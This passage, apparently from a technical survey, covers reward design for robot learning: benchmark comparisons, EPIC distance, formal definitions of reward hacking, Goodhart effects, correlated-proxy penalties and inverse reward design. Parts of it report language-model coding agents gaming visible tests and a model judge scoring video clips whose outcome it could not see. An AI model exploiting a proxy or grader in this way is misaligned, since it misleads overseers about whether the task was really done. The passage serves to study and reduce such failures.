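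Several designs take this further. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains one model to write both answers and criteria, while separate, fixed models screen the criteria and grade the answers. Without this screening, the model could make its own criteria easier to meet. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system, trains a separate model to write criteria that expose the policy's weaknesses, and rewards it for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. Those rubrics keep the new criteria tied to the original goal, but the new criteria may also inherit the rubrics' omissions. If no prepared rubric mentions taking the same drug twice, the criteria writer has little incentive to add it unless the policy's answers happen to differ on that point.

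## Search with and without the fitness function compared

The papers on Eureka, REvolve and RDA each report that the new method beats its rivals, but they use different tasks, language models and training budgets. In October 2026, a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic released BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in a single framework, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Some of the methods have access to a measure of success and others don't, so BIRD gives some idea of how much worse a search does when F is hidden. The team also rated videos of the trained robots, and the ratings often disagreed with the benchmark's own measure.

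### Six methods under the same conditions

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks from four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Share of test episodes in which the arm succeeds on at least one step |
| MuJoCo | 5 simple bodies that run, hop, swim, balance or reach | Distance covered, time balanced or final distance from a target, rescaled |
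| Assistax | 4 ways of helping a person, such as feeding | Share of steps with the tool at its target and a contact-force condition met |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | Forward speed as a share of 1 m/s, multiplied for crawling by the share of steps inside a tunnel |

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward and also judged the videos for RDA. A search usually trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, but CARD, which works on one reward at a time, trained only four. Within each suite, all methods used the same learning algorithm and settings.

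RDA was the only unsupervised method of the six; the other five had access to a measure of success. On Meta-World, this was the benchmark score itself. On the other 11 tasks, about half of the total, the supervised searches ranked their candidates by a substitute for that score, the *reference reward*. This is the reward function that comes with the benchmark, and BIRD withholds it from the model writing the rewards. For the walking humanoid, the reference reward depends on posture, speed and effort, while the benchmark score depends only on speed.

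REvolve was the strongest of the six overall. BIRD ran it with the benchmark's measures in place of human ratings. Li and colleagues also used an automated version of REvolve in their tests of ARBO, so neither comparison shows what human judgement would have added.

RDA was less consistent on the assistive and humanoid tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude from their own tests that RDA matches or exceeds Eureka's success rate. BIRD's results support this only in part, although BIRD used a different language model and different learning algorithms. CARD scored lower than the methods that trained 40 policies, but the gap was smaller than one would expect given that CARD used a tenth of the training.

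### Thirty design choices

A published method combines many design choices, such as how much of the search history the language model sees, or whether each policy starts from scratch. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested 30 of these choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks with five runs each. They measured a choice's effect as the change in score divided by the standard deviation of the baseline methods' scores on the same task. For example, if the baseline scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a choice that raises the average to 0.6 has an effect of 0.5.

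Only four of the 30 choices clearly helped. With this many tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement, so the true number may be slightly lower. Most of the other choices helped on some tasks or methods, but not consistently.

Revising rewards over several rounds also mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test on Meta-World, each Eureka search produced 80 rewards over a varying number of rounds. A single round of 80, with no feedback, did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. When each search produced only 16 rewards, a single round did worst on three of the ten tasks, and the number of rounds made little difference on the other seven.

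On many of these tasks, then, Claude often wrote a good reward without any feedback, and F mainly served to identify it.

### The same search with two signals

REvolve and RDA differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of using F. ERA-U and ERA-S, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues built, give better evidence because they differ only in the signal that ranks the candidates. ERA-U uses Claude's rating of how fully a video shows the task completed, while ERA-S uses the same measures as the other supervised searches.

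Both are modified versions of RDA. Claude describes what a reward is meant to do before writing the code. The search also pauses training at up to 20 points and judges the policy that earned the most under its own reward, not simply the last one. This protects against a policy that gets worse late in training, and it doesn't require F. (It has no effect on Assistax, where the software evaluates each policy only once.)

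The researchers chose this design after trying 24 configurations on four difficult Meta-World tasks. The final one, ERA-U, had a success rate 21 percentage points higher than RDA's, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 32. The configuration it was based on had scored only one point above RDA, with about a third of the training. In the last step, the researchers changed the rule for choosing a policy, removed early stopping and increased the number of policies to 40, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

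The best of 24 configurations will tend to look better than it really is on the four tasks used to choose it. But when the researchers combined the results with a Bradley-Terry model, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, whether they included every task, left out those four, or left out all seven tasks used during development.

Every method got the maximum score on one task, balancing a pole. These are the methods with the highest average score on the other 20:

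| Method | Tasks led |
|---|---|
| ERA-S | 9 |
| ERA-U | 3 |
| ERA-S and ERA-U tied | 1 |
| RDA | 2 |
| REvolve | 2 |
| RF-Agent, which searches a tree of earlier rewards | 2 |
| Eureka | 1 |

Access to a measure of success therefore seems to help, but the evidence is not conclusive. If access made no difference, ERA-S and ERA-U would be equally likely to lead each of the 12 tasks that only one of them led, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. More surprisingly, ERA-U ranked above all the published supervised methods. In this benchmark, how the search was organised mattered at least as much as access to F.

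However, ERA-U benefited from F indirectly. Its searches never used the benchmark score, but the researchers used that score to choose among the 24 configurations. A designer with a hidden fitness function could copy ERA-U but could not tune it this way for a new task. ERA-U, ERA-S and RDA also start each policy from the best one so far, while the other methods start from scratch. By the fifth round, their policies can have had up to five times as much training. This can't fully explain ERA-U's lead, because RDA has the same advantage and did less well.

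The benchmarks are also public, so Claude's training data may have included their reward functions and success conditions, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge. If it did, the unsupervised searches weren't working entirely without F. The researchers tested only robot control and didn't systematically vary the model that writes and judges. ERA-U might do worse with a weaker judge, or on a goal for which nobody has published code.

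### Better policies, but no closer to the reference reward

As a search improves its policies, its rewards might be gradually getting closer to the reference reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues checked this using EPIC distance, which was designed to compare two rewards without training a policy (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*).

Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because rewards that differ only in scale or by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) have the same best policy. EPIC removes both differences in two steps. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

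$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states drawn at random and A is a random action. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the reward for this transition and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average from the reward, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and of any constant added to every reward.

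The second step computes both standard versions on a sample of transitions, finds their correlation ρ, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance no longer depends on the rewards' scale.

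On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward (a correlation of 0.92). Rewards from the Gran Turismo method were at about 0.3, and random rewards were at 0.65. On MuJoCo, the rewards from all four methods were at between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, either because sensible rewards for simple tasks are similar or because Claude had memorized the originals.

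Over five rounds on Meta-World, the rewards' distance rose slightly for every method. Among the 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, the distance fell only for CARD. A reward's distance also barely predicted the rank of its policy's score, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo.

This is less strange than it seems. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward perfectly. If R is the right reward, the loss is at most

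$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of a reward and K, which is at least 1, measures how well the sample covers the transitions that optimal policies make. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.2, the limit is at least 320 times the typical reward. But a lifetime of rewards of that size adds up to only 100 times the typical reward, so the theorem guarantees very little at the distances in BIRD.

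A large distance doesn't guarantee a bad policy either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world where actions have no effect, so all policies do equally well however different the rewards are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also criticises EPIC for ignoring how the environment responds to actions. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so both pairs rank all policies identically, but EPIC can treat them as different.

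The choice of transitions may also matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues took theirs from an already competent policy, while Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage, for instance from random actions. Most reasonable rewards agree near success, but an untrained arm spends its time elsewhere. Two rewards that agree near the goal may differ greatly in whether they ever get the arm there.

### Where people and the benchmark disagree

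Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They scored completion from 1 to 5, and for most clips they also scored naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched how they expected the task to be done. The table compares completion scores with benchmark scores, both rescaled to 0 to 1. For HumanoidBench, the benchmark score is the reference reward as a share of the total that counts as success.

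| Suite | Benchmark average | Raters' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Assistax, the raters are probably wrong. They saw an arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark is more likely to be wrong. Its reference reward favours fast forward movement in roughly the right posture, and the raters accepted little of this as walking or crawling. They judged all nine policies that earned more than 75% of the reference reward to be unnatural.

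These figures are rough. The uncertainty range for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench has only two tasks. The raters also knew the tasks well, so their judgements may differ from other people's. Even one person's naturalness ratings are not very stable. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip again, the two ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.91 for completion.

Still, nine out of nine is hard to dismiss, and it means that the benchmark score is a stand-in for what people want. A humanoid that lurches forward at 1 m/s gets the full walking score. ERA-S's lead over ERA-U shows that access to the benchmark's measures helps a search raise the benchmark score, which isn't necessarily what a person asking for a walking robot wants. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, not to compare methods, so the ratings don't show which method's robots people would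 prefer. RDA's uneven results on HumanoidBench could even be partly to its credit if its judge marked down lurching gaits as people did, but this is speculation.

On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude's completion ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as on weaker policies. Errors in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement, but the human raters' difference stayed near 0.23 at every level. This suggests that such a judge becomes less useful as the policies improve, which could limit how far an unsupervised search can go.

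The judge also receives only 20 frames per rollout, or one for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step Assistax episode. In some early clips the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, but Claude scored them anyway. The researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips, and they then rendered them again from better angles.

### A force that the video does not show

In the scratching task from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to find a spot on a simulated person's right arm, press on it with a force of 3 newtons and move at 0.1 metres per second. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that one of their scratching robots applied more than 3 kilonewtons, over a thousand times the target.

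DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), German accident-insurance guidance for industrial robots that work beside people, limits sustained force to 150 newtons on the upper arm and 160 on the lower arm. Brief impacts may reach twice that. The scratching robot's force was about twenty times the limits for sustained contact and ten times the limits for brief impacts. The simulator uses simple rigid shapes with no soft tissue, so the force on a real arm might be different. But the shapes also don't dent, so a light touch and a crushing one can look the same on video.

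The reference reward is not much help either. When the tool is close to the spot, its scratching term is

$$4\left(\frac{v}{v^*}\,e^{-v/v^*}\right)\left(\frac{f}{f^*}\,e^{-f/f^*}\right)$$

where v and f are the speed and force, and v* and f* are their targets. The force factor is about 0.37 at 3 newtons, 0.27 at 6 and 0.0005 at 30. At 3,000 it is practically zero, but it never becomes negative. A robot that already presses with 30 newtons therefore loses almost nothing by pressing a hundred times harder.

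A separate term gives up to 1 per step for placing the tool correctly, whatever the force, while the scratching term gives at most 0.54. A robot that crushes the arm at the right spot can therefore keep about 65% of the reward available from these two terms. A search that ranks policies by this reward would rank a gentle scratch higher if it found one, but it could also rank the crushing robot above a harmless one that never reaches the arm. Hinckeldey and colleagues also provide an optional term for the person's preferred force, by default 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, which likewise falls to zero without becoming a penalty.

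The simulator computes the contact force at every step, so a judge could receive it along with the video, as the Gran Turismo judge received game data. But the designer would first have to realise that force matters and that the video doesn't show it.

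## Optimising a stand-in for a hidden objective

A search without access to the fitness function F has to optimise a stand-in, and some facts about F may be impossible to learn from the evidence it has. For example, if a gentle scratch and a crushing one look the same on video, a judge can't distinguish them by watching more video.

### Fitness functions that fit the evidence equally well

A search works from the written goal q and the feedback it collects. If two fitness functions would have produced the same goal and the same feedback, the search behaves identically whichever one is true. It can't return the best reward for both unless the same reward is best for each.

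*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for rewards that a program infers from demonstrations or comparisons. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and the true one is then only *partially identifiable*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This matters only if the two rewards have different best policies.

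Suppose the designer who wrote "Lift the cube gently" cares about either dents or noise, and nothing in the feedback shows which. Three policies are available:

| Policy | Fitness if dents matter | Fitness if noise matters | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no dents but loud | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, quiet but leaves dents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, fairly good at both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

C has the highest expected fitness, and this holds as long as the probability that dents matter is between 0.3 and 0.7. But a search that maximises fitness under a single reading of "gently" will always choose A or B, because C isn't the best policy under either reading.

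The odds have to come from outside the feedback, for instance from what people usually mean by "gently". Comparing the averages also requires both fitness functions to use the same scale. If avoiding noise were worth three times as much as avoiding dents, B would average 1.5 and C 1.4.

### When a stand-in is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when optimising a stand-in could do harm. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

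$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the return from one while lowering the return from the other. This depends only on whether such a change exists, not on the learning algorithm. The definition also assumes that the true objective is a reward function, so it excludes goals that no per-step reward can express.

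In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true objective gives each clean room a value of 1. A stand-in that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, although it scores some unequal plans the same. A stand-in that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more.

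This example assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The result changes if it can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The stand-in that counts the attic and bedroom looked safe before, but it is now hackable because it gives these robots 1 and 0.9, while their true values are 1 and 1.9.

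The main theorem shows that, in any finite environment, when all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

The proof is short for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose the true value of some policy π equals that of a 60% mixture, which follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst otherwise, but its stand-in score equals that of an 80% mixture. Then a 70% mixture is truly better than π but scores lower on the stand-in, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore give matching percentages for every policy, which makes their rankings identical. For policies that choose afresh in each state, the proof instead relies on expected return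 being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state.

The theorem still holds if we consider only the set of all policies within a small distance of the stand-in's maximum, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable stand-in that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal.

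In reward search, the outer loop chooses from a finite set of a few dozen trained policies, so a judge could lose some detail without ever reversing the order of two policies. The inner loop adjusts continuous probabilities, so the stricter result applies to the reward code.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a behaviour with a low stand-in score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable stand-in may also work well in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking it before deployment.

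### More capable agents

In 2022, few experiments had tested how capability affects reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan's team also varied the agents' network size, their training time, and how precisely they could act and observe. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward collapsed once capability passed a threshold.

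More recent results for language models are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents that could see only some of the tests for their programs. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a smaller gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests, but the gap never reached zero. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference between them showed up only on the hidden tests.

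*EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. GPT-5 and o4-mini had higher rates on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one test environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

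Further reinforcement learning can increase how often a model exploits its reward, a comparison of two related models suggests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that had this extra training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9% respectively. It considers this suggestive for one family of models, but does not infer a general effect of scale because other comparisons also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

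These findings needn't contradict the 2022 experiments, in which Pan's team made an agent more capable while it trained on a particular flawed reward. Comparisons of finished models are different because a stronger model can more often do the task as intended and has less need of an exploit. Reward search is closer to the 2022 experiments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that stronger searches will widen the gap between high scores and natural robot movement unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or feedback.

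### Accurate on average but wrong after training

A learned reward can be almost perfect on its training data and still produce a useless policy. Suppose a designer trains a reward model on 1,000 recorded steps of the gripper. The model correctly gives 1 in the 500 steps where the cube hangs in the air, and correctly gives 0 in another 499. In the remaining step, the gripper blocks the camera and the model gives 1 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that exploited this kind of error by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

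The average error on the recordings is 0.001. But blocking the camera takes one quick movement and lifting the cube takes many careful ones, so an agent that maximises discounted return may learn to block the camera and stay there. Its average error is then 1. The general relationship is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\tilde R - R|\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{data}}(s,a)}\,|\tilde R - R|\right]$$

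where R̃ is the stand-in, R the true reward, and μ(s, a) the share of time spent taking action a in state s. The trained agent blocks the camera 1,000 times as often as the recordings do, which turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 1. A low training error therefore gives little protection if training can make rare situations common.

A stand-in can also mislead without any rare mistake. Describe a gripper policy by two numbers between 0 and 1. One, x, is the share of attempts that lift the cube, and the other, y, is the grip force as a share of the maximum. Let the stand-in be x + y and the fitness x − y/2. Training that raises the stand-in as fast as possible increases x and y equally until x reaches its limit, and after that it can only increase y:

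| Stage | x | y | Stand-in | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Fitness rises and then falls while the stand-in keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with the same geometry in more dimensions. The values of μ for all policies form a solid with flat faces. A path that follows the stand-in has to turn when it meets a face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

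One study tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a stand-in is optimised harder. It used small artificial worlds with up to 512 states and paired random true rewards with stand-ins that differed from them by varying amounts. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on the choice of worlds and rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same thing would happen with robots.

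They propose stopping early, using a rule that provably avoids the drop. In the gripper example, stopping when x reaches its limit keeps fitness at 0.75, although a lift with no excess force would score 1. Stopping at the right moment requires some knowledge of how far the stand-in's direction can differ from the fitness function's. A designer whose fitness function is hidden would have to guess this.

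### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict definition of reward hacking. They argue that designers choose a stand-in because it matches the true objective on the behaviour those designers have in mind, which the paper calls the base policy, π₀. A stand-in is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the steps π₀ takes. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than π₀.

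In a traffic simulator where some of the cars are autonomous, researchers used average speed as a stand-in for the true aim, short commutes. Under normal human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other cars waiting indefinitely.

Their theorem limits the damage. If π never does anything that π₀ never does, then

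$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here J is the average reward per step, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward over the base policy's steps. The term χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_{π₀} − 1 over the new policy's steps, so it grows when π is often in situations that are rare under π₀.

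The camera example shows how this works. If the 1,000 recorded steps represent the base policy, r is about 0.998. These are the changes in true reward, in standard deviations, for two policies that both earn the maximum from the stand-in:

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the cube up, as in the recordings | 1 | at least +0.94 | +1 |
| Blocks the camera | 999 | at least −1.00 | −1 |

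A correlation of 0.998 can't rule out the disaster, but χ² separates the two policies clearly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

In practice, a second network learns to distinguish steps of the two policies, which provides an estimate of χ².

Developers of language models already penalise distance from a base policy, but they usually measure it with the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices. KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so in the camera example the harmful policy's penalty is ten times the good one's, compared with about 32 times for the √χ² penalty. Small changes in action can also add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot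 that answers a single prompt, measuring actions is equivalent to measuring situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues report these median true rewards, where higher is better and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Stand-in alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
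| Stand-in with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Stand-in with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in every setting and improved on the base policy, though it missed most of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation. The chatbot's "true" reward was only a larger reward model, which a policy could also exploit.

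Each penalised result uses the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required the true reward. The formula for λ has the same problem, because calculating r requires knowing the true reward on at least some steps. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to, which a gripper that starts from random movements doesn't have.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition. It trains the policy to do well under the worst case among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the stand-in. The paper reports better worst-case results in five environments, but the designer still has to choose the correlation.

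### A written reward as evidence

A reward can work where it was designed and fail elsewhere. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over rewards with twelve adjustable numbers. The resulting reward failed in a later test because of an exploit that didn't exist in the search environment.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the setting the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass. She expects grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava.

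Rewards in this work are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. From Alice's weights w̃ and her training environment M̃, the robot works out how probable each set of true weights w is:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

The vector φ̃ holds the average feature counts when the robot follows Alice's reward in her training environment, so w^⊤φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were true. The number β describes how reliably Alice picks good rewards. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the fraction compares her choice with the alternatives. P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of w before the robot sees her reward.

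The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero for every reward Alice could have written. Changing the lava weight in w therefore doesn't change the numerator or denominator of the fraction. The robot can learn something about grass from her reward, but its beliefs about lava stay at the prior.

The robot then needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the route ξ that does best under the worst of them:

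$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Suppose each step costs 1. A short route takes five steps, including one across lava, and a long route takes nine steps on dirt:

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| **Average** | **−5** | **−9** |
| **Worst case** | **−15** | **−9** |

Maximising the average sends the robot through lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Under the worst-case rule, the robot takes the long route. For the three gripper policies above, both rules lead to C.

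The worst-case rule also depends on where zero is set, since adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks safest. In preliminary tests, measuring rewards relative to the average behaviour in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for a whole route.

In the main tests, lava covered 5% of each new map, and robots that used inverse reward design entered it much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava because one gave target-like readings for it. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Alice's reward then depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw observations, so it was harder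 for the robot to find weights that matched the behaviour she wanted and to judge how uncertain those weights were.

### When the evidence is a sentence

The same reasoning can apply to a written goal. People already interpret language this way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) models a listener who infers reward weights w from an utterance u:

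$$P(w \mid u, H) \;\propto\; P(u \mid w, H)\;P(w)$$

P(u | w, H) is the probability that a speaker with weights w would have chosen utterance u in the present situation. H is the speaker's horizon, or how far ahead the speaker is thinking. When the listener knows H, the calculation is equivalent to inverse reward design.

In simulations, a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind generalised too far and did worse than one who took the speaker's words literally. A listener who treated the horizon as unknown drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this risk.

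When the fitness function is hidden, the setting in which the designer wrote q matters as much as the words. If the designer of the gripper has only worked with foam cubes, the goal "Lift the cube" is no evidence about whether dents matter. The same words from someone who has just watched the gripper crack a glass cube are weak evidence that cracks are acceptable. The searches described earlier keep many candidate rewards but rank them by a single measure of success rather than a range of possible fitness functions.

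A sentence is harder to interpret than a reward function, however. A robot can work out what Alice's reward would make it do in her training environment, but a sentence doesn't determine any behaviour until someone interprets it, so the calculation needs a model of how designers choose their words. Designers may also be wrong about the agent. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats users' mistaken beliefs about what an agent can do as a cause of badly specified rewards. For example, a designer who thinks the gripper's motors are too weak to crush the cube won't mention force, even if keeping the cube intact matters a lot.

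### Objections to inferring the objective

Inference can't recover an objective that the prior leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants. An objective that depends on contact force has the same problem if the simulator doesn't record contact force. In such cases, more evidence may make the robot more confident in a wrong objective.

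The model of the designer can be wrong too. The formula assumes that Alice is roughly good at choosing rewards and, as the paper acknowledges, makes no allowance for systematic errors. Most of the experts Booth and colleagues studied made such an error, forgetting that rewards accumulate. A robot that relied on one of their rewards might infer that the designer wanted it to drink forever.

Computing Z̃(w) exactly is also impractical, because it requires the behaviour that every possible reward would produce. Sampling 1,000 alternatives is feasible on a small grid, but a robot that has to learn each behaviour by reinforcement learning would need 1,000 training runs, compared with at most 80 in a whole Eureka search. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried an approximation that takes less computation. It treats the behaviour under Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated it, but it still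 needs a planner, and they describe planning as the bottleneck.

The worst-case rule can also make a robot too cautious. It avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and for the same reason it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using this uncertainty well. In the gripper example, one question about dents and noise would raise the expected fitness from 0.7 to 1, because the answer would determine whether the search should choose A or B. The question is worth asking if the designer knows the answer and the burden of asking it is less than 0.3 on the same scale.
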